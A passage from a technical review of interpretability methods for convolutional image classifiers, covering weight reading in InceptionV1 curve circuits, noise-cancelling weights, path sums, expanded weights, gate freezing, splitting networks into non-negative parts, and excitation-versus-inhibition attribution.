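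The hand-written circuit's ability to detect curves is weak support for the reading, because a programmer who had never seen InceptionV1 could also write a curve detector. Its responses also depend on radius and orientation in a similar way to those of the trained detectors. This is better support, because the program was written to the same layer-by-layer plan without access to the trained values. The similarity shows that the connections the team could explain are enough to produce the main behaviour on clean drawings. The trained network's other weights may still be needed for its detectors to work on photographs.

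Since 2021, researchers have automated parts of this work, mostly the search for features and connections. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of directions, using only a few at a time. Gorton found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known orientations, and split some units that respond to several things into simpler features.

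So the original family of ten was incomplete, and some of the sources and targets in a full curve circuit are directions rather than units. The reading procedure can handle this. If $\mathbf{n}_1$ and $\mathbf{n}_2$ are directions in adjacent layers, the weight between them at each offset is

$$\mathbf{n}_1^{\top}\, W[u,v]\, \mathbf{n}_2.$$

But rectification acts on individual units, so the sign of this number guarantees less than the sign of a weight between two units does.

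Others have automated the choice of connections. EXP-CAM scores each connection by its weights and the activity of its source. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* presents a method that extracts a small sub-network for each image category, and reports that these sub-networks share anywhere from under 1% to over 99% of their parts. Such methods can cover far more of a network than a person can, but someone still has to work out what the selected weights compute.

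### Weights that cancel noise

Brain researchers often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart from recordings at many sites, then infer that the sites with large weights are involved in the difference. Before the Circuits work began, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this inference can fail completely.

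In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

The best readout has weights of +1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is equal in magnitude to the first's, although the second sensor contains no information about the signal. Its activity isn't evidence against the signal either, because $d$ is independent of $s$.

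This can also happen to a unit in a rectified network, since $s$ and $d$ can both be non-negative. The table compares different ways the disturbance can enter the second input, with $d$ between 0 and 1.

| First input | Second input | Readout that recovers $s$ | Weight on second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s + d$ | $d$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | −1 |
| $s + d$ | $2d$ | $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | −0.5 |
| $s + d$ | $1 - d$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | +1 |

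The second input is unrelated to $s$ in every row, but its weight can be negative or positive. The weight depends entirely on how the disturbance is spread over the two inputs.

An uninformative input can even have the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues constructed two classes whose averages differ only in the first of two channels, while the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because adding the second channel cancels noise. This lowers the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation with the class to 0.92.

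Their remedy is to keep two things apart. The weights form a *filter*, which extracts the signal. The *pattern* shows how strongly the signal appears in each input. For a single linear output $y$, the pattern is

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[\mathbf{x}, y]}{\operatorname{var}[y]},$$

which is (1, 0) for all three rows of the table. Computing it requires data, because the weights alone don't determine it.

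#### Whether trained image networks do this

In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended the argument to deep networks and tested it on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. For each unit, they estimated the part of the input that carries the unit's output, subtracted it, and measured how well a linear readout could recover the output from what remained, with poorer recovery indicating a better estimate.

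Several estimates of the signal in VGG-16 were compared on 50,000 ImageNet photographs not used for fitting. If the weights themselves pointed along the signal, subtracting the part of the input in that direction should have removed most of the information. It removed some in the first layer, but in the higher layers it did little better than subtracting the part in a random direction. Patterns computed from covariances did much better in every layer, so the weights seem to be shaped largely by what the units have to cancel.

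Because rectification sets negative sums to zero, a unit only has to cancel disturbances on inputs where it would otherwise be active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore also fitted separate patterns for positive and negative pre-activations. This helped in the final fully connected layers but made little difference in all but one of the convolutional layers. For a convolutional unit, a reader can therefore usually start with the plain covariance.

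This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a unit's weights as a picture of what it detects. It also partly affects feature visualisation. For the last row of the table, maximising the readout requires raising both inputs, so an optimised image would contain the feature that drives $x_2$ even though that feature has no connection with $s$. Photographs that excite the unit are a useful check because the inputs vary together in them as they normally do.

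#### What survives of the sign

The sign of a weight still gives the direction of its local causal effect. In the first row of the table, raising $x_2$ alone lowers the readout. But on images where $x_2$ is high, $x_1$ is higher by the same amount, so the readout doesn't change.

"Inhibits" is therefore accurate in the Circuits diagrams, but "counts as evidence against" needs more support. There is some for the curve detectors, because opposed curves accompany their lowest pre-activations. A pattern computed over photographs would provide the same check for any other connection with little extra work. If the weight and the corresponding entry of the pattern are both negative, the source tends to be active when the target's sum is low. If the weight is negative but the entry is near zero, the weight may serve to cancel something that reaches the target through another input.

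### The many small weights

Reading only the largest weights leaves most of the weights unread. The team's diagrams of the early layers list up to 50 source units for each target. For a target in mixed3b, that is about a fifth of the channels in mixed3a. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that examining the many small weights soon becomes impractical, and that nobody knows how much they matter.

A rough calculation shows why the size of individual weights can't settle this. Suppose ten of the 256 sources have weights of 0.2 at all 25 positions, and the remaining 6,150 weights have a size of 0.01. If every source has an activation of 1, those ten sources contribute 50. The small weights contribute 61.5 if they all have the same positive sign, but typically less than 1 in size if their signs are random. Their combined effect on a given image therefore depends on whether the small weights in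 use tend to have the same sign, which a ranking by size doesn't show.

The team thought networks trained to have few non-zero weights might help, because their tail of small weights would be short. But it considered any conclusions about ordinary networks drawn from them speculative. The small weights in an ordinary network could be left over from training, or they could carry features that the network spreads thinly over many units.

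## Combining weights across several layers

A weight between adjacent layers describes one step of a computation, and InceptionV1 has more than twenty steps. To find out how a texture detector in conv2d2 affects a unit two layers later, one has to combine the weights on either side of a rectification. The disinhibition example multiplied the two weights in a single chain, and the same arithmetic extends to any number of chains and layers.

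### A unit as a sum over paths

One can write rectification as multiplication by a gate, $\max(0, z) = g\,z$, where $g$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose unit $k$ has weights $v_{jk}$ from units $j$, which in turn have weights $w_{ij}$ from earlier activations $a_i$. Substituting one weighted sum into the other gives

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j b_j\,g_j\,v_{jk} + \sum_{i,j} a_i\,w_{ij}\,g_j\,v_{jk}.$$

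Each term in the sum is the product of the weights and gates along one path through the network, multiplied by the activation or bias where the path starts. More layers only make the products longer. At a max pooling layer, the gate is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the others. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) writes out this sum for networks with rectification and max pooling. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that also handles biases, average pooling and batch normalisation with fixed statistics. Neither version covers local response normalisation, which divides by an amount that depends on the image, so in InceptionV1 the sum is exact only from mixed3a onwards.

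The product of the weights along a path is the same for every image. It is positive if the path contains an even number of negative weights and negative if the number is odd. A path that starts at a rectified activation therefore contributes either a term with that sign or nothing.

The image determines which paths are open. Two units usually have many paths between them, some positive and some negative, and a small change in the first unit affects the second by the sum of the contributions along the open paths. The first unit can therefore excite the second on one image and inhibit it on another, whereas a single weight between adjacent layers has the same sign for every image.

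One advantage of path products over single weights is that they don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the hidden units in between, since rescaling a unit leaves the product unchanged.

There are too many paths to read one by one, though. Gonon and colleagues added up the absolute path products of a trained ResNet18, a classifier with skip connections, and got 1.3 × 10³⁰. The square root of the sum of their squares was only about 250. Together, these figures imply at least 10⁵⁵ paths, nearly all with a negligible product. They used the total to bound the network's errors on new images, but the bound was about 30 orders of magnitude too large, partly because it treats every path as open at once. Much of the total also seems unnecessary. Nineteen rounds of removing small weights and retraining cut it to about 10¹⁷, and for the first 11 rounds the network was more accurate than the original.

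### Expanded weights

An expanded weight sums the products of the weights along every path between two units, as if every gate were open. For the two layers above, the expanded weight from $i$ to $k$ is $\sum_j w_{ij}v_{jk}$. In a convolutional network the sum also runs over positions, so a 3×3 filter followed by a 5×5 filter gives a 7×7 grid of expanded weights.

*Visualizing Weights* computes expanded weights with gradients. Once the software has skipped or replaced the nonlinear operations, the remaining network is linear, so the gradient of a target unit with respect to an earlier layer no longer depends on the image and equals the whole grid of expanded weights. This takes one backward pass and doesn't require knowing how the program stores the weights or which variable belongs to which layer.

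Expanded weights are most commonly used to skip bottlenecks. The compressed units in a bottleneck often respond to several unrelated things, so naming them would be hard and not very informative. The expanded weights connect the large filter directly to the channels before the bottleneck, which are easier to name. However, they ignore the bottleneck's rectification. If a bottleneck unit has weights of +1 from A and −1 from B, the expanded weights show B as an inhibitor of whatever the unit excites. But on an image without A, the unit outputs zero whether or not B is present, so B has no effect.

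Expanding the weights can also make a circuit simpler to explain. Unit 208 of mixed3b detects black-and-white patches in the centre of its field. Its strongest inputs from mixed3a are five units that distinguish black and white from colour, which leaves five similar connections to explain. The expanded weights to conv2d2 show that their combined effect makes the unit respond to the absence of colour in the centre.

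The summary works here because colour detectors inhibit the black-and-white units, which excite unit 208. The main products of weights are therefore negative, and adding them loses little information. Even so, the expanded weights show the direction of the effect better than its size. If the earlier black-and-white unit with three colour detectors has a weight of +1 to the target, the expanded weight from each detector is −1, so three responses of 1 should lower the target by 3. They lower it by only 1, because the first response already reduces the unit in between to zero.

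Weights expanded across several layers often form smooth blobs and rings, which *Visualizing Weights* compares to electron orbitals. They appear, for example, when unit 268 of mixed3b is expanded back to conv2d1. The article calls the smoothness typical but leaves open what it means. Some of the smoothness may come from the method, since replacing max pooling with average pooling blurs the expanded weights.

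### Where positive and negative paths cancel

*Visualizing Weights* also reports a case in which expanded weights are misleading. Unit 345 of mixed3b detects boundaries between objects, partly from changes between fine and smooth texture. It responds to a change in either direction because high-low frequency detectors facing either way excite it. Unit 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences these detectors, yet the expanded weights between unit 89 and unit 345 are close to zero. A reader relying on those weights would wrongly conclude that fine texture does not affect the boundary detector.

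A small version shows why. Let $L$ and $R$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, and let

$$P = \max(0, L - R), \qquad Q = \max(0, R - L), \qquad T = P + Q.$$

The target $T$ equals $|L - R|$, so it depends only on fine texture. The weights on the path from $L$ to $T$ through $P$ multiply to +1, and those on the path through $Q$ multiply to −1, so the expanded weight from $L$ to $T$ is 0. The same holds for $R$. But the two paths are never active at the same time. More fine texture on the left raises the target when $L$ is larger than $R$ and lowers it when $R$ is larger.

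Expanded weights probably cancel for other units besides boundary detectors. The conv2d1 units that respond to an edge whichever side is dark add the outputs of two filters with opposite weights, so expanding those weights back to the pixels would also give roughly zero. The same should happen wherever a network ignores a difference by combining detectors for both cases. An expanded weight near zero is therefore poor evidence that two units are unconnected.

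*Visualizing Weights* lists some remedies but doesn't test them. One is to find the largest gradient that any image can produce between the two units, which is +1 in the small version. Another is to take the gradient on a particular image. A third is to collect gradients from many images and factorise them into a few typical cases.

### Freezing the gates on one image

Around any image where small changes leave the gates as they are, the network is a fixed linear function plus a constant, as *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) derives from the path sum. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, built a tool that extracts this function. It runs the network on an image $x_0$ and freezes each nonlinear operation in the state that the image produced. Rectification becomes a mask of zeros and ones, max pooling becomes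 a fixed choice of positions, and a normalisation that depends on the image keeps its mean and standard deviation. A second image $x$ then passes through the frozen network, which computes

$$F(x_0)\,x + r(x_0).$$

Feeding in an image of zeros gives the residual $r$. Feeding in a single non-zero pixel and subtracting $r$ gives that pixel's column of $F$. Feeding in $x_0$ gives exactly the original output.

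For the boundary detector, freezing recovers the information that the expanded weights lose. An image with more fine texture on the left gives a coefficient of +1 for $L$, and its mirror image gives −1. However, each result holds only for the image used.

When Navarrete Michelini and colleagues applied the tool to image classifiers, most of each class score came from the residual, and $F$ did not resemble a template of the object, as they had thought it might. Averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, the residual's share was 78.5% in AlexNet, 85.5% in VGG-19, 91.6% in Inception v3 and 95.0% in DenseNet-161. They suggest that the share rises in better classifiers, but the trend is loose, since the share was lower in ResNet-152 (81.1%) than in the much less accurate SqueezeNet (84.3%).

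The residual consists of the paths that start at biases. The image can matter a lot even when the residual is large, because it opens and closes those paths. The levelling-off network from earlier, $1 - \max(0, 1 - a - b)$, is an extreme case. When $a + b$ exceeds 1, the inner unit outputs zero, so $F$ is zero and the residual supplies the whole output of 1. The inputs still caused that output by switching off the inner unit. Following only the weighted paths from the pixels would miss this kind of influence, and by these figures those pixel paths account for a fifth of a typical score or less.

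To recover information about position, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues also sent the bias contributions back to the pixels. The maps looked random, with positive and negative values side by side. But when they assigned each pixel to the class to which it contributed most, the pixels assigned to the top classes were mainly on the objects.

### Gates that are partly open

A frozen gate treats a unit just below its threshold the same as one far below it. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) replace this zero-or-one gate with a gradual one, but only on the backward pass from the class score to the pixels. The forward pass stays the same, so the classifier gives the same answers. They first called the method "excitation pullbacks" and now call it "semantic pullbacks".

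The motivation is to average over similar images. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is $z$ on the given image and is normally distributed around $z$ on similar ones, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The unit is then active on a fraction $\Phi(z/\sigma)$ of them, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function used to define GELU, and this fraction becomes the gate. With $\sigma = 1$, the target sums of 2, −3, −1.5 and 1 from the rectification example get gates of 0.98, 0.001, 0.07 and 0.84. A similar treatment of max pooling also gives a share to positions whose values were close to the maximum.

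A soft gate is never negative, so it preserves the sign of each path, but it changes how the paths add up. The table gives the coefficient of $L$ in the boundary example under each treatment.

| Gates | $L = 1$, $R = 0$ | $L = 0$, $R = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| all open (expanded weights) | 0 | 0 |
| frozen on the image | +1 | −1 |
| softened, $\sigma = 1$ | +0.68 | −0.68 |

Softening thus moves part of the way back towards the expanded weights, and $\sigma$ controls how far. This argument depends on pre-activations having a standard size, such as batch normalisation produces. The default $\sigma$ for rectification is 0.6, which would make no difference to a unit like 3b:379, whose pre-activations are usually far below zero. In the original InceptionV1, each channel would need its own $\sigma$.

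Satkiewicz and colleagues compared soft pullbacks with ordinary gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet50, the average infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of disturbing the image, was 83.3 for gradients and 6.0 for pullbacks. Pullbacks did better in 33 of 40 comparisons across the two convolutional networks tested, but not in all of them. For example, with FusionGrad, which averages over random disturbances of the image and the weights, ordinary gradients had the better faithfulness correlation on ResNet50, at 0.344 against 0.306.

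Following the pullback for ten steps towards the class "ostrich" adds visible necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches, whereas ten gradient steps mostly add noise. This indicates that the paths contain coherent class features that hard gates break up. But when gates are partly open, the path sum no longer equals the unit's value, so the result doesn't exactly describe what the network computed on that image.

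### Splitting a network into two without negative weights

All of these methods add positive and negative paths together. Zimmermann and Loho keep them apart by rewriting a rectified network as the difference $g - h$ of two networks whose weights are all non-negative. The rewriting is exact and needs no training. It rests on the identity

$$\max(0,\ a - b) = \max(a, b) - b,$$

which follows from adding $b$ to both arguments of the first maximum and subtracting it again outside.

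Each unit's activation $a$ becomes a pair of numbers whose difference is the original value, $a = a^+ - a^-$. The weights split into their positive and negative parts, $W = W^+ - W^-$, with both parts non-negative, and so do the biases. A layer then computes

$$\begin{aligned}
z^+ &= W^+a^+ + W^-a^- + b^+, \\
z^- &= W^-a^+ + W^+a^- + b^-,
\end{aligned}$$

and passes on

$$a^+_{\text{new}} = \max(z^+, z^-), \qquad a^-_{\text{new}} = z^-.$$

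Subtracting the second line from the first gives $z^+ - z^- = Wa + b$, the original pre-activation. By the identity, the difference between the two members of the new pair is therefore the original activation. A negative weight now acts as a positive connection from the plus member of the source pair to the minus member of the target pair.

The target in the worked example has weights of +1 for A and −0.5 for B, and a bias of −1. Writing the rectified activations as the pairs (A, 0) and (B, 0) gives $z^+ = A$ and $z^- = 0.5B + 1$.

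| A, B | $z^+$ | $z^-$ | New pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| 0, 4 | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |

The differences match the target's activations. For this first step, $z^+$ is the excitation and $z^-$ is the inhibition plus the threshold. In the second and third rows the original unit outputs zero, but the pairs (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) still show how much inhibition there was.

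Two layers are enough for the boundary detector. With the pairs ($L$, 0) and ($R$, 0) as inputs, the split gives

$$g = 2\max(L, R), \qquad h = L + R, \qquad g - h = |L - R|.$$

The influence of $L$ is no longer zero. Raising $L$ by 1 raises $h$ by 1 on every image. It raises $g$ by 2 if $L$ is already larger than $R$, and by 0 if $L$ is well below $R$.

By the monotonicity theorem, raising any member of an input pair can't lower $g$ or $h$. But Zimmermann and Loho define their gradients with each pixel value $x$ split evenly into the pair $x/2$ and $-x/2$. A brighter pixel therefore raises one member and lowers the other, so the theorem doesn't rule out a decrease in $g$ or $h$.

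#### Batch normalisation and max pooling

Under the split, batch normalisation with fixed statistics can be treated as another convolution, in which a negative multiplier swaps the two members of a pair. Average pooling acts on each member separately, and skip connections add the plus members together and the minus members together.

Max pooling needs its own identity. For the pairs in one window,

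$$\max_j\,(a_j^+ - a_j^-) = \max_j\Big(a_j^+ + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i^-\Big) - \sum_i a_i^-.$$

If the four pairs in the table form a window, the minus members add up to 6.5 and the pooled pair is (8.5, 6.5). The difference of 2 is correct, but both members are much larger than before. Zimmermann and Loho therefore offer a shortcut that passes on only the pair with the largest difference, here (3, 1). This loses the guarantee that made the split attractive. If the first pair changes from (3, 1) to (3, 2.5), the last pair, (2, 1), now has the largest difference, and the plus output falls from 3 to 2 although an input rose.

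#### Growth and its correction

Adding the two layer equations instead of subtracting them gives

$$z^+ + z^- = |W|\,(a^+ + a^-) + |b|,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute weights. Nothing cancels, so the totals tend to grow from layer to layer, much as the path total did in ResNet18. Silent units contribute too, because they pass the same number into both networks and rely on the final subtraction to remove it. In the late layers of VGG16, Zimmermann and Loho saw values of about 10¹⁸. Computers store numbers of that size in steps of about 128, even at double precision, so an ordinary class score disappears in the rounding.

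The correction uses the freedom to choose the pair, since adding the same number to $z^+$ and $z^-$ changes neither their difference nor which is larger. In the experiments, the program multiplies a layer's values by 0.1 whenever one exceeds 10, then adjusts the pairs until their differences match the activations of the original network. The adjustment depends on the image, so the corrected values no longer come from one fixed pair of monotone networks.

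The gradients of $g$ and $h$ explode for the same reason. The gradients with respect to $a^+$ and $a^-$ add up to the product of all later absolute weights, and the program subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of that sum from each. Setting $\alpha = 0$ keeps the true gradients of the split, while $\alpha = 0.5$ leaves only multiples of the ordinary gradient. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.4$ for VGG16 and $\alpha = 0.3$ for ResNet18.

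### Testing the split on heat maps

Zimmermann and Loho used the split to draw heat maps of the parts of an image that contribute to a class score. SplitCAM multiplies activations by the corrected gradients at a chosen layer, SplitGrad uses the gradients alone, and SplitLRP passes the score backwards in proportion to each contribution. They chose the layers and settings on 50 images and tested them on another 566 with outlined objects.

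The table gives the best score among the chosen settings, leaving out those with $\alpha = 0.5$. Different rows come from different split methods and layers.

| Measure | VGG16, split | VGG16, best baseline | ResNet18, split | ResNet18, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hottest pixel lies on the object (higher is better) | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.972 | 0.971 |
| share of heat on the object (higher) | 0.651 | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
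| selectivity: score left as the hottest regions are disturbed (lower) | 2.727 | 2.792 | 3.503 | 3.517 |
| drop in score over the hottest 20% of pixels (higher) | 2.414 | 2.474 | 1.395 | 1.757 |
| change in the map after small changes to the image (lower) | 0.282 | 0.375 | 0.219 | 0.131 |

The split methods do best in four of the five rows on VGG16. On ResNet18 they do best in two, both by tiny margins, and are clearly worse in the other three. The measures also give conflicting results. The SplitCAM map that found the object 93.8% of the time on VGG16 scored 4.711 for selectivity, worse than a random map's 3.570. Removing the SplitCAM map's hottest 20% of pixels lowered the class score by about as much as removing random ones.

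SplitGrad improves on the ordinary gradient when a little of the split is mixed in, but the exact split alone does much worse. At a late layer of VGG16, the hottest pixel lay on the object in 89.8% of images with the ordinary gradient ($\alpha = 0.5$), in 95.6% at $\alpha = 0.35$, and in 40.1% at $\alpha = 0$, where the gradients are those of the two monotone networks.

When Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of VGG16's last three layers with random numbers, the ranking of pixels in SplitLRP's maps hardly changed, with correlations of 0.999 or higher. The SplitCAM and SplitGrad maps changed much more. A map that barely depends on those layers can't explain how the network chose a class. Zimmermann and Loho attribute SplitLRP's result to values growing so large that the final weights have little effect.

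All of these tests concern heat maps over images. None checks whether a reader has correctly interpreted a particular weight, or a total over positive or negative paths. The natural reading of $g$ as the evidence for a class and $h$ as the evidence against it did hold on handwritten digits for small networks that Zimmermann and Loho trained from the start as a difference of two networks. The second network, given an inverted copy of the digit, responded to missing strokes, such as those that would turn a 3 into an 8. Zimmermann and Loho could not establish the same separation in the split versions of VGG16 and ResNet18.

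## Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

Feature visualisation shows what excites a unit. To find out what inhibits it, researchers usually reverse the search and look for images that minimise the unit's pre-activation. Hamblin and colleagues argue that these are the wrong images for this purpose, and propose studying images in which excitation and inhibition are both strong.

### What the lowest values leave out

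They first argue that rectification turns every negative sum into zero, so the network can't have learned its negative weights to produce very negative sums. The target from the worked example, with weights of +1 for A and −0.5 for B and a bias of −1, shows when a negative weight affects the output.

| Image contains | A | B | Target's sum | Output | Output without B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
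| neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| both | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A search for the lowest sum finds the image with B alone. Deleting the weight doesn't affect later layers on that image, only on the image with both.

The images with the lowest activations are still somewhat useful because they contain whatever inhibits the unit most. For curve detector 3b:379, they contained curves at the wrong angle, which makes sense. But they don't show whether the inhibitor ever appears alongside the unit's preferred feature. If it never does, the inhibitory weight never changes the output.

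Hamblin and colleagues also found that the images that inhibit a unit most are often meaningless to people. In an experiment, participants tried to predict these images from the unit's preferred ones. They succeeded for units in the first layer but not for units in later layers.

The arithmetic of the two cases suggests why. A first-layer filter receives pixel values of both signs, so reversing the sign of every input reverses the weighted sum:

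$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(-\mathbf{x}) = -\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}.$$

If a light stripe to the left of a dark one excites a first-layer filter most, then among patches of the same contrast, a dark stripe to the left of a light one inhibits it most. Later layers receive only activations of zero or more, so if feature A excites a unit there, no image can supply "minus A". The images that produce the unit's lowest activations instead show another feature, B, and a person who has seen only A cannot tell which of several hundred features B is. Curve detectors may be an exception, because their inhibitors are also curves.

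In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on ten units from a middle layer of ResNet50. In each task, participants first studied either no reference images or 36, which were the unit's preferred images, the images that produced its lowest responses, or a mixture. They then saw 100 pairs of images. For each pair, they chose the image they thought would produce the larger response, then learned whether they were right. The mixture helped them no more than the preferred images alone, and they did worse with only the lowest-response images.

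However, when Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate ResNet50 units, a mixture of preferred and lowest images worked much better than preferred images alone. In their example, a network trained to imitate a dog detector using only images of dogs may learn mainly the differences between breeds, and not learn that cats and aeroplanes leave the unit silent. The lowest images may help simply as examples of what the unit ignores, even if they contain nothing in particular that inhibits it.

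### Signed attribution

To find images with strong excitation and strong inhibition, one needs to measure the two separately. Hamblin and colleagues use gradient times activation. For a target unit with pre-activation $z$ and the activations $a_i$ of some earlier layer, where $i$ runs over channels and positions, the attribution of $a_i$ is

$$A_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}.$$

The excitation $P$ is the sum of the positive attributions, and the inhibition $N$ is the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. If the earlier layer feeds the target directly, the gradient is the weight, and $P$ and $N$ are the $E_j$ and $I_j$ from the section on rectification. For the image with both A and B, $P$ is 3 and $N$ is 2.

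With more layers in between, the gradient sums over the open paths, so the sign of an attribution can change from image to image, as it does for the boundary detector.

Attribution has to target the pre-activation rather than the activation. When inhibition outweighs excitation, the activation is flat at zero, so its gradient is zero and every attribution is zero on exactly the images of interest.

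#### When the sums add up

Splitting a unit's value into excitation and inhibition makes most sense if $P - N$ comes close to the value itself. This property is called completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that it holds exactly for rectified networks without biases. In such a network, multiplying all the inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies the output by $t$:

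$$z(t\,\mathbf{a}) = t\,z(\mathbf{a}).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i} = z(\mathbf{a}).$$

Max pooling and average pooling scale in the same way, so they don't change the result. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, add that in these networks gradient times input agrees with Integrated Gradients, a slower method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the real one. With an all-zero reference, every other image on the line is a dimmed copy of the real one and has the same gradient, so the average equals the gradient at the real image.

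With biases, something is missing from the sum. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes out the correction for any starting layer. In the notation used here it is

$$z = P - N + \sum_{n\ \text{later}} b_n\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial b_n},$$

where the last sum covers every bias between the chosen layer and the target, including the target's own. For the image with both A and B, this is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0.

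Hamblin and colleagues checked how much the missing term matters in practice. They ran all the ImageNet validation images through several models and compared 20 class outputs with their summed attributions. The sums generally tracked the outputs, but not at the pixels, in very early layers or in networks with batch normalisation.

Much of this follows from the formula, because starting further back puts more biases between the starting layer and the output, so the sum leaves out more. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues had the same problem when they traced class scores all the way back to the pixels and found that most of each score was in the residual.

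In InceptionV1 there is another gap in the earliest layers, because local response normalisation doesn't scale with its input. With the exponent of 0.5 from the second normalisation layer, the attributions to one normalised value $\hat a_i$ add up to

$$\sum_m a_m\,\frac{\partial \hat a_i}{\partial a_m} = \hat a_i\,\frac{k}{D_i}.$$

If the channels in the sum contribute as much to the divisor $D_i$ as the constant $k$ does, half of the value goes unattributed.

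Batch normalisation causes trouble because subtracting a mean is equivalent to adding a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Grabska-Barwińska tested more directly how much biases matter by setting them to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. Most of the modern ones stopped working, and all the ones that failed used batch normalisation. InceptionV1, AlexNet and the VGG networks lost almost no accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone studying the original InceptionV1, although a network can keep its accuracy while its individual units change quite a lot.

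In ResNet50, the missing term can be larger than everything else. For a photograph of a gazelle, the network's score for "gazelle" was 18.3, but the summed attributions were negative at many layers, which would imply more evidence against a gazelle than for one. Grabska-Barwińska gradually removed the biases while retraining the network, which kept over 99% of its performance. The attributions then summed to 20.2 at every layer, equal to the new score.

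She suggests that biases allow a network to pass a signal along through negative weights. Suppose that

$$h = \max(0,\ 5 - x), \qquad y = \max(0,\ 5 - h).$$

For $x$ between 0 and 5, $y$ equals $x$. At $x = 2$, $h$ is 3 and its attribution to $y$ is −3, while the attribution of $x$ is +2. So $y$ seems to receive only inhibition measured at the middle layer and only excitation measured at the input. Both attributions are correct. In the middle-layer attribution, the rest of $y$ comes from the bias of 5, and $h$ is best understood as the amount by which $x$ falls short of that bias.

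Both $P$ and $N$ depend on the layer at which one measures them, so calling an image "60% inhibited" makes little sense without naming the layer.

### Maximally tense images

A maximally tense image gives a unit large positive and large negative attributions at once. A score such as the smaller of $P$ and $N$ can identify these images, because it is high only when both are high. The pre-activation alone can't, because the positive and negative attributions can cancel. In the worked example, with A at 30 and B at 60, the target's sum is 30 − 30 − 1 = −1, the same as on a blank image. $P + N$ doesn't work either, because it is the same for an image with $P = 60$ and $N = 0$ as for one with 30 of each.

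Hamblin and colleagues use curve detector 3b:379 to show that excitation and inhibition can combine in different ways. In some tense images, one part of the image excites the unit and another part of its receptive field inhibits it. An attribution map is then easy to read, because the positive and negative regions are separate and one can see what the photograph contains in each.

On other images, the excitation and inhibition come from the same place through different channels. A map is little help here. Grabska-Barwińska's maps, for example, sum the attributions of all channels at each position, so a patch that contributes +5 through one channel and −5 through another looks the same as a patch that contributes nothing through any channel.

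A patch that contains only one feature can still excite and inhibit a unit at once if the source units are imprecise. The small curve detectors E and F from earlier have weights of +1 and −1 to the large detector. F responds weakly to E's curve, so a clean drawing of that curve produces an excitation of 1 and an inhibition of 0.3 at the same spot.

#### Splitting one image into two

Hamblin and colleagues make the second kind of tension visible by inverting the attributions. They separate an image's attributions at an earlier layer into positive and negative sets, then optimise a new image for each set. One new image shows what excites the unit in the original photograph, and the other shows what inhibits it. Because they make the split in the channels, the method works even when the excitation and inhibition come from the same patch.

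The inhibiting picture shows the inhibition present in a particular photograph, where it competed with a particular excitation. An image optimised to drive the unit as low as possible can also include stronger inhibitors that were absent from the photograph.

#### A map of attributions

One tense image shows only one way a unit can be excited and inhibited at once, so Hamblin and colleagues adapted the activation atlas to see the range of ways. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the original method, which runs a million images through a network and keeps one activation vector from each, taken at a random position. The UMAP algorithm lays the vectors out in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. The method then divides the plane into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell and optimises an image to match each average.

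An attribution atlas applies this idea to the attributions for a single unit instead of the layer's activations. An activation vector describes everything the layer has detected, including features that the unit ignores, so two photographs with the same amounts of A and B may have activations that are far apart if one is full of grass and the other full of water. If the unit has no connection to the grass and water channels, the photographs have the same attributions and the atlas places them at the same point.

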